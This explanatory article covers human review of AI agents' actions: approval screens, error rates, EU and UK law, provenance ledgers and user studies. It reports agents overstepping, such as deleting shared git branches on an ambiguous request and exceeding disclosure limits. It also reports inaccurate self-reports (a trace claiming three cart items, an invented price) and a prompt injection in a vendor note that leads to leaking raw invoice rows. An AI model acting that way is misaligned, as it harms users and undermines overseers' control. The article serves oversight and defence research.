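# Human approval of AI agents' actions: what reviewers need to see, and what logging costs

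## What happens when an AI agent asks for approval, and when is a yes meaningful?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. A person sets the goal, and the agent chooses the steps. Because those steps can include deleting files, spending money or sending messages in someone's name, many agent products stop before certain actions, ask a person for a yes or no, and wait for the answer. The question is called an approval request, and the person who answers it is the reviewer.

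### The agent loop and where a person can step in

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model can act only by writing out, in a fixed format, the name of a tool and the exact arguments for it, such as a command that deletes a file or a message and the address to send it to. Ordinary software around the model reads this proposal, runs it and adds the result to the text that the model takes in next. The model then proposes another action or produces a final answer. A long task can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework from Meta, defines agents more abstractly, as systems that perceive the world and act on it towards a specified objective. In the cycle described here, the agent perceives by taking in tool results and acts by calling tools.

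Approval happens after an agent proposes an action and before the action is carried out. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes one implementation. The agent writes code, and the software scans it for sensitive tools (database writes, calls to outside services). If it finds one, it pauses and resumes only after someone approves. Operators can also make approval automatic, in which case the software still pauses but no person reviews the action.

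People can also approve a plan before the work starts, or read the record once it is over. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners set limits in advance, follow the execution as it happens and review the result. How closely they look depends on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure.

A plan is quick to review, but it rarely contains the exact arguments of each action, and the agent may change course after reading something new. Approving single actions shows the reviewer the exact arguments but causes constant interruptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends approval at points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, alongside monitoring and batch review. Reading the record afterwards covers every action without slowing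 the agent down, but by then a reviewer can only repair any damage. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, proposes such a ledger of actions as a lighter method than approval. It adds that actions open only to later review should be easier to undo than actions that need approval.

Whenever they review an agent's actions, reviewers seldom look at everything that happened. The log is the stored record of the agent's inputs, actions and results, and it can run to thousands of lines. The trace is the account of the agent's steps that a reviewer sees, perhaps five lines of summary. If the trace leaves out a line the reviewer needs, a complete log does not help. D'Oro and colleagues ask that agents expose their inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions at a depth "suitable to inform oversight", but they do not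 specify how much detail that requires.

### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents overstepped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes adapted versions of several of them. The cases are instructive, though Anthropic had a product reason for choosing them, since the article presents a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces a human reviewer with an automated one.

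One of them concerns git, the system in which most programmers keep their code. A git branch is a separate line of work where someone can try out a change without disturbing the main version. Local branches are on the programmer's own computer, and remote branches are on a server that colleagues share. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of their names, and issued a command to delete those branches.

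The user wanted fewer branches, so they had clearly authorised something, but their request was ambiguous. "Old" might mean untouched for a year, or already merged into the main version. "Branches" might mean only the local ones, whose removal affects nobody else. "Clean up" might even mean "show me a list first". The agent didn't ask which was meant, and chose an interpretation that could destroy other people's work.

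Anthropic instructs its automated reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches, for example, does not authorise a batch deletion. Applying this rule to every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, which is to have it choose the steps, so Anthropic exempts file reads and edits inside the project folder. It is still hard to judge what the user has authorised. Anthropic found that the reviewer had recognised the danger in most of the dangerous actions it wrongly allowed, but had misjudged whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent.

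If the server accepts the deletion, that shows only that the agent had the access rights, not that the user intended it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools distinguish what an agent may technically do from what its user intended.

Suppose now that the software had paused and displayed the command, as Claude Code does by default. Git users usually delete a branch on a server with a variant of "push", the command that otherwise uploads work. A user who sees "push" and a name pattern, and who expects some tidying on their own machine, may well press yes. They have then consented to the command, but it is doubtful that they have consented to the loss of a colleague's branch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Here, the user would need to know which branch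 names match the pattern, who created those branches, and whether their contents exist anywhere else. The paper also cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that a person approves differs from the action that the software executes. A name pattern allows a mild form of this, because a colleague may create a matching branch after the user approves the command but before the software runs it.

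### Four conditions for a meaningful yes

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to ask when a person overseeing an AI system is effective. They treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and they conclude that the person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, all at once. Their examples are factory robots, hiring tools and university admissions, so applying these conditions to approval requests extends their argument a little.

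Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For an approval request, this depends largely on timing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent has already taken an irreversible step before it asks, the exchange is notification rather than control. A refusal also has to hold. An agent refused one delete command may look for another way to the same end, which is presumably why *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. If the user loses an afternoon by refusing a request, refusal is an unattractive option,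 but the user still has causal power.

Reviewers have epistemic access when they know enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible answer would lead to. In the branch case, the user would need at least the names of the branches, the fact that they are on the shared server, and some sign of whether they contain unfinished work. Reviewers also differ in what they already know, so someone who has never heard of a remote branch needs an explanation that a working programmer would find tedious.

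Shavit and colleagues raised this problem in a 2023 OpenAI white paper, when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They imagined a user who asks an assistant for ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and notices too late for a refund that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Requiring approval for purchases is an obvious remedy. They wrote that the key challenge was then how the company deploying the agent should ensure that users have enough context to understand what they are approving. They noted that users with many approvals to give must give each one quickly, and asked whether practices such as minimum review times could keep the reviewer from becoming a "rubber stamp". They left these questions open. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) still describes how often to ask for approval as unresolved, because too many prompts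 lead to mechanical approval, and with too few the prompt may arrive after an irreversible step.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as a person's ability to decide on any course of action open to them and then follow through. Sleep deprivation or boredom can remove it. Their example is the job of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Acting quickly doesn't rule out self-control, and a worker who hits the stop button by reflex still has it in their account. For reviewers to meet this condition, approval requests must be ones that an ordinary person can still pay attention to. Approval fatigue, the decline of attention as requests repeat, makes that harder.

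The easiest condition to overlook is that the reviewer must have fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. The reviewer of an agent's action is usually the user, whose wish to get the job done can conflict with reducing risk. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hiring manager who must invite the best candidates and also check the selection system for unfairness. They also warn that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may let its output stand if they think they couldn't justify the override. An approval dialog that requires one click for yes but an explanation for no would encourage the same behaviour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers cannot keep out reviewers with bad intentions, but argues that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions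 more likely.

On this account, the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are also the conditions of moral responsibility, so a reviewer who lacks any of them is not morally responsible for the outcome, even if their approval is on record. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) regard this as the most critical failure of badly designed oversight, which creates an illusion of control in which people have responsibility for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it. Companies may find this arrangement convenient, and Sterz and colleagues report critics' concern that oversight can serve merely to legitimise imperfect systems.

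The definitions use loose words, especially "sufficient" and "fitting", and Sterz and colleagues decline to say how much effectiveness is enough. They defend this by arguing that a factory and an admissions office need different things, which seems right. But it makes the conditions better for identifying a meaningless approval than for confirming a meaningful one. People have to measure whether a particular approval dialog works.

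### Two error rates

The failure to look for is over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the habit of letting an automated result replace one's own search and thought. Sterz and colleagues point out that this habit is especially likely with systems that perform well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, reviewers may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". People also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that was right.

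The overall approval rate does not show how often reviewers make either mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which is compatible with both excellent review and no review at all. Telling these apart requires two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted actions that they approve. The table calculates both rates for an invented set of 1,000 requests, of which 70 are harmful and 930 are harmless and wanted.

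| Reviewer | Share of all requests approved | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Approves 93% at random | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Refuses exactly the harmful ones | 93% | 0% | 100% |

The gap between a reviewer's approval rates for legitimate and unsafe actions is a rough measure of how much their judgement contributes. If their answers don't depend on the action, the two rates are equal on average. A reviewer can get a perfect score on either rate alone by refusing everything, which makes the agent useless, or by approving everything, which offers no protection. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the gap, because if one request in a thousand is harmful, a person who always says yes is right 99.9% of the time.

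The right balance between the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate depends on the stakes. The expected harm per request is *h* × *U* × *C* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *L*) × *c*, where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *U* is the unsafe approval rate, *L* is the legitimate approval rate, *C* is the harm from a harmful action that gets through, and *c* is the harm from a wrongful refusal. If one request in a thousand is harmful, and approving it does a thousand times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, a one-percentage-point change in either rate matters about equally. For a command that could wipe a customer database, the unsafe approval rate matters far more.

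Anthropic's tests of its automated reviewer show the tradeoff in practice. The company reports a false-negative rate, which is the same as the unsafe approval rate, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions blocked (one minus the legitimate approval rate). A fast first filter let through 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsidered the actions the filter had flagged, reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions let through to 17%. A fair comparison of the two versions therefore needs both rates.

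Measuring either rate requires knowing which actions were harmful. This is difficult because, as the branch case shows, the same deletion can be what one user wanted and a disaster for another. Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The collection therefore leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed, and those cases matter most for judging reviewers. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting actions they already know are harmful.

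### Legal tests of human involvement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out detailed legal requirements for human oversight, but it covers only high-risk systems and does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies it from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under the article, but a coding agent that tidies branches probably would not. Systems on the market before the relevant date must follow the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for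 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires providers to deliver a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Most of this corresponds to epistemic access and causal power, and the clause on over-reliance relates to self-control. The list doesn't mention the overseer's intentions or include a general duty to approve individual actions. The closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

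*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes from Article 14 that an initial consent screen is not enough for agents, because oversight requires that a person can withdraw permission mid-task and that some component can actually stop a call. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the clause on over-reliance. They argue that it places the duty mainly on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the duty to enable "awareness" to be difficult to enforce. A provider might comply on paper by adding a warning label, which does not help a reviewer facing the fortieth prompt of the day.

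Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as decisions necessary for a contract. The wording does not settle whether a token click by a human means a decision is no longer "solely" automated and so falls outside the article. Article 22 remains in force in the EU. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have settled their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

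The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A manager who clicks to approve each of an agent's hundred rejections of job applicants, without opening any of the applications, would have trouble showing meaningful involvement.

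## What must a reviewer see of an action and the steps before it?

That manager could at least have opened the applications. With an agent's actions, the most important fact is often several steps back, and the reviewer can't tell from the request that there is anything to look up.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices against the accounts and says that the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. If the user approves, the auditor receives the raw rows that the user meant to withhold.

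A careful user might open the attachment and notice the rows. But if the agent had computed totals from records it was told not to use, opening the attachment would not help, because a total doesn't show which records were used to compute it.

### Violations that no single step contains

The paper calls a violation local if a reviewer can recognise it from the proposed action and its arguments, as with a transfer to a forbidden recipient, and cumulative if the reviewer must also connect the action to earlier events. Printing the recipient in bold would reveal the forbidden transfer but not the violation in the invoice case.

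Cumulative violations can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases, each within the single-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. In another example, an insurer wants a manager to see any account with more than $250,000 of recent losses. The software checks an account when its losses are $210,000 and sends it for an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the software doesn't repeat the check.

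In the hardest case for a reviewer that Kurady and colleagues describe, an insurer escalates any application with three or more irregularities. The software finds four. Later steps correct an address, remove a claim as a duplicate, and dismiss a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. That leaves one irregularity, so nobody escalates the application. Each removal is defensible, and no single one would have prevented escalation, but together they decide a question the company had reserved for a person. A reviewer who sees "1 irregularity" sees a figure that correctly reflects every step. Kurady and colleagues therefore want software to recompute such figures from the raw records. Their examples are hypothetical, and several of the researchers list addresses at a company, runctrl.ai.

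Some experimental evidence suggests that agents do this unprompted. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. With no check, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a check that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. With a check that added up the disclosures, it never exceeded the limit, and none of the harmless runs were blocked. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the frequency depends on the model.

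OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in the company's internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. Steps that looked acceptable one at a time could together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session and alert the user. The company says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions in a small set of replayed cases, but it gives no rates.

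Even the full history of a task is sometimes not enough to show a reviewer that something is wrong. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. If it offers one free slot when the person has an ordinary meeting and a different one when they have a confidential interview, its choice reveals something about the reason, even though each message is harmless by itself. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. They also had nine language models judge such runs step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight never objected, and the other objected three times. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight caught the problem in all 30 trials and the other caught it in 17. A person at an approval screen also sees only one run, so in these cases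 it's better to keep the reasons away from the part of the agent that writes the proposal.

### Tracing a file back to its sources

For the invoice case, a reviewer needs to see where the data in report.csv came from and which steps it passed through. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, lists what software has to record about each tool call: the tool, its argument values, the result, and the later steps that used the result.

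*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes an approval interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that gets these facts from a recorder outside the agent. The recorder logs the agent's calls and their effects rather than relying on the agent's description of them, since an agent misled by a planted note may describe its work wrongly. The design assumes that an attacker can write text that the agent reads, but cannot alter the user's restriction or the recorder.

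In the invoice case, the recorder first notes that the agent read the raw rows. When the agent writes report.csv, the tracking software gives the new file the ancestry of everything that went into it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources from which a file *z* descends, and the agent writes a new file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the rule is

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

The new file's record lists every source of every input, even those the agent copied nothing from. This is deliberately cautious, so that a sensitive source never drops out of the record unnoticed. When the agent asks to send the file, the monitor determines that the auditor would receive a file derived from raw invoice rows, and compares this combined effect with the user's restriction.

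Knowing that a file was derived from the raw rows isn't enough, though, because a proper summary is also derived from them. The monitor must also take into account whether the agent summed the rows or copied them, which is harder to establish for arbitrary code than for a simple copy command.

The monitor first checks whether its records are complete enough to judge the action, and returns "unknown" if they are not. Otherwise it returns "violation" if the effect breaks the restriction and "allowed" if it does not. Merging "unknown" with "allowed" would make an action with no recorded history look safe. Merging it with "violation" would raise alarms over mere gaps in the records, and reviewers would probably learn to dismiss them. A separate "unknown" verdict also lets the software pass the case to a person and state which evidence is missing.

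Influence is harder to trace than files, because an agent can let a document affect its choice of recipient without copying a word of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that traces both this kind of influence and copied content, including through the agent's stored memory. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that the same researchers built, it found 93.5% of the real flows from a source to a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. NeuroTaint analyses runs only after they have finished, so in this form it can't help a reviewer decide on a request during a run.

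### Four versions of the same request

The ledger's screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, followed by the file's history and the exact tool, file and recipient of the pending action. One statement just above the buttons connects them: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation. The reviewer decides whether it is one and can open the events the statement is based on.

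To test this design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for a total of 960. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and had up to 12 steps. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means a more demanding task.

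| Interface | What it shows | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Prompt with arguments | Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and every event, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
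| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Participants were better at telling legitimate actions from unsafe ones with the ledger, not just more suspicious. The gap between their approval rates for legitimate and unsafe actions, a rough measure of what a reviewer's judgement contributes, grew from 36.7 percentage points with the conventional prompt to 61.7 with the ledger. The share of comprehension questions they answered correctly rose from 57.1% to 81.7%.

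Most of the improvement came from extra information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points from the conventional prompt to the log, and by another 8.3 from the log to the ledger, which organises the same facts. After adjustment for task type, task length and differences between participants, organising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may help a good deal or not at all. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

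The study design doesn't show which information helped participants, because the log adds the user's restriction and the event history at the same time. The restrictions also came from invented scenarios rather than from the participants themselves. A user who typed "summary totals only" ten minutes ago may gain less from reading it again, although one who typed it yesterday may gain as much as the participants did.

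The extra information takes time to review. At the median times, a hundred requests would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 55 with the ledger. Reviewers decided roughly five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, but the workload was almost the same, so organising the evidence seems to save some searching but little reading. Even with the best of the four screens, people who knew they were in a study approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

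The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests (23%) with the log and the same number with the ledger. That rate is no worse than the ledger's overall rate, and 30 decisions is a small sample, but reviewers would most want a ledger in these cases. The researchers suspect that a single sentence compresses too much when data has passed through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

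### When the monitor misses something

All the consequence statements in the user study were correct. In real use, the monitor has to identify the consequences itself, and a wrong summary may leave a reviewer who relies on it worse off than having no summary. The researchers acknowledge this risk and propose a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

They did test the monitor without people. It flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two. The 107 harmful actions it caught included 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. All 120 harmful actions are scripted variants of only 24 templates from the researchers' own benchmark, so performance elsewhere could be quite different.

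The monitor can also work without a reviewer, using a gate that blocks every action with the verdict "violation" or "unknown". Two agents running on small open models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 hostile runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Each check took about 24 milliseconds, far less than half a minute of a person's attention.

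The full monitor caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations. It caught 48 without the links between files, 30 without the user's own restriction, and 16 without any accumulated history. Removing the user's restriction also raised false alarms from 5 to 15 in 120. A generic warning that an action is sensitive is evidently a poor replacement for what the user said.

All of this assumes complete records, but many real tools will not report everything they do. With part of the records missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80. Forbidden actions in one agent's runs rose only from 6 to 8 in 120, because the gate kept blocking actions it couldn't verify. But completion of harmless work fell to 76.7%, compared with 83% and 88% for the two agents with full records. A company that wants to block whatever it can't verify therefore has a practical reason to improve its recording first.

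### Formulas instead of highlighted cells

The volunteers in the ledger study could only say yes or no, but people who work alongside an agent often want to ask about a step or correct it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first watched eight people use an agent in Microsoft Excel that paused at each step, described the step in plain language and highlighted the cells it had changed.

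The highlights did not help much because they showed where values had changed but not the formulas behind them, and clicking through a large range of cells was impractical. Participants often did not know what to question, and they could not ask why the agent had chosen one method over another. They hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict how the correction would affect later ones, and they had no way to go back.

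The redesigned agent, PISTA, shows the formula, the range it reads from and the cells it fills. If one formula changes 500 cells, the user checks one formula. PISTA pauses only when it changes data or calculations, or makes a choice that affects later steps, and it bundles minor operations. Users can ask about a step or edit it. An edit that affects later steps creates a new branch, so users can experiment without losing the old version. Before starting, PISTA also lists its assumptions, such as how it will treat missing values, and the user can change them.

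Sixteen people then used both PISTA and a plain version that made its changes directly and summarised them afterwards. With PISTA they gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done (an average of 4.38 relevant points against 2.94), wrote shorter instructions and noticed slightly more problems per session (2.12 against 1.75). But their results hardly improved, with 53% of the task requirements met using PISTA and 50% without it.

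Sabouri and colleagues' evidence suggests that people who follow the steps understand them better and feel more in control. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that oversight requires taking part in the work rather than reviewing it afterwards. Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one said this made them feel less need to be thorough. That is worrying when almost half of the requirements were unmet, and it looks like the start of over-reliance. Only six of the 16 participants used the formula display, so the study provides little evidence about that feature by itself.

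### Tying a yes to one exact action

A good approval screen is of little use if the software then runs a different action from the one the person approved, and researchers have documented such mismatches. Approval therefore has to be tied to the action's exact arguments, so that any change to them cancels it.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a simple check for payments. The software records the recipient and amount when the user approves, then compares them with the outgoing request at sending time. If anything differs, the software stops the payment and shows the approval screen again.

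*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the arguments, the target objects, the permitted changes and the things that must stay as they are. Each approval works once, and a change in the target, the value or the surrounding state voids it. In the git case, a colleague can add a matching branch after the user has approved the deletion, and the same command would then delete that branch too. Comparing arguments would miss the change, but an approval that covered the list of matching branches would lapse. Comparing arguments would also miss a change to the contents of report.csv, which the agent could rewrite after approval without renaming the file. Strict binding will sometimes cancel an approval over a harmless change and prompt the user again, so designers have to choose which changes void an approval.

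Binding also guarantees only that the agent runs the approved action. Sending report.csv to the auditor would pass every such check. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a review screen that shows the tool, the operation, the target, any quantity limits, the destination, and whether the evidence is current, stale or missing. It adds that the screen must not imply that an action is right just because every check passes.

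Commercial products fell short of this in the early summer of 2026, when Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Anthropic's Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and a technical record in the browser marked the action as not requiring approval. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, permission to read or delete files in a folder lasted for the whole session and still applied when a user reopened that session. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw this permission within the app. As far as they could tell, users had to rely on any controls the operating system had or uninstall the app.

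## Do an agent's sources and stated reasoning help people find its errors?

Many agents show reviewers their stated reasoning along with the action they propose or the answer they reached. Stated reasoning is the text a model writes as it works through a task before acting, or a summary of that text. Some agents also link to the pages they used. Designers hope this information will help people notice mistakes, but it can also lead them to stop checking.

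### The cost of checking

Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations even when those are wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people check an output if that takes little enough effort and otherwise accept it, which is often a rational choice. On this account, an explanation helps only if it makes checking more worthwhile than redoing the task or accepting the output unchecked.

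Suppose an agent's answers are wrong one time in ten, a wrong answer wastes an hour of the user's time, and doing the task by hand takes 20 minutes. A user who trusts every answer loses an average of six minutes per task. A four-minute check that catches every error is therefore worth making (ignoring the time needed to fix the errors), but a ten-minute check isn't, even though it is quicker than doing the task by hand. If the four-minute check catches only half of the errors, it saves an average of three minutes, which is less than it takes, so it is sensible for the user to skip it.

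Real users don't know how often the agent is wrong, so they have to guess. A fluent explanation may lower their estimate without making the agent's work any quicker to check, in which case it increases over-reliance. Much of the disagreement about explanations is over whether they do more to speed up checking or to make users less careful.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

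In the first study, the researchers designed three tasks on which the agent would sometimes fail, and participants ran all three at once. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and read a trace containing the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

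In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Many complained that the trace was long and repetitive, which made checking laborious.

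The second study tested three kinds of summary meant to reduce that burden. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text with citations justified the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests, and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one met. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct.

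| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because people can easily see that the plan is sensible and miss a bad step. For example, looking up two aquarium prices and comparing them is the right plan even if the agent made up one of the prices. The specification directed attention to the result instead, but participants found it disconnected from the agent's work and went back to the full trace more often.

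The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The ranking justified a proper test of the specification, which the researchers ran next.

For the third study, they linked the specification to the trace, so that clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

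The results are in Hedges' *g*, a measure that expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. It includes a small correction, *J*, because small samples tend to exaggerate such differences. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 270.8 seconds on average with the original interface and 229.6 with the new one, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. So

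*g* = *J* × (*M*new − *M*old) / *s* ≈ 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65.

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the improvement in speed at finding errors was moderate. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1% (*g* = 0.18). When people missed an error, they were considerably more confident in their wrong answer with the new interface (*g* = 0.85).

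The effect sizes come from a sample of 12 people, so the true values could be very different. The 95% confidence intervals for speed (−1.54 to 0.12) and accuracy (−0.52 to 0.94) both include zero, so the results are consistent with no effect. The interval for misplaced confidence (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero. The speed and confidence figures also compare judgments that had the same outcome, and these may come from different people and tasks.

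The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the original interface and the same number with the new one. Accuracy improved only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original interface and none with the new one. In the terms used for approval requests, the legitimate approval rate rose and the unsafe approval rate stayed at 46%.

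People's confidence also became a less useful sign of whether an answer was right. With the original interface, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.05 out of 7 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so a doubtful reviewer had some reason to look again. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. Each wrong-answer figure is based on only 11 missed errors, so the result may not hold up in a larger study.

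The ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. (Whether agents describe their own reasoning accurately is a separate problem.) Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect that free access to the web reduced the difference between the two interfaces, because many participants did the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use.

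### What only the reviewer knows

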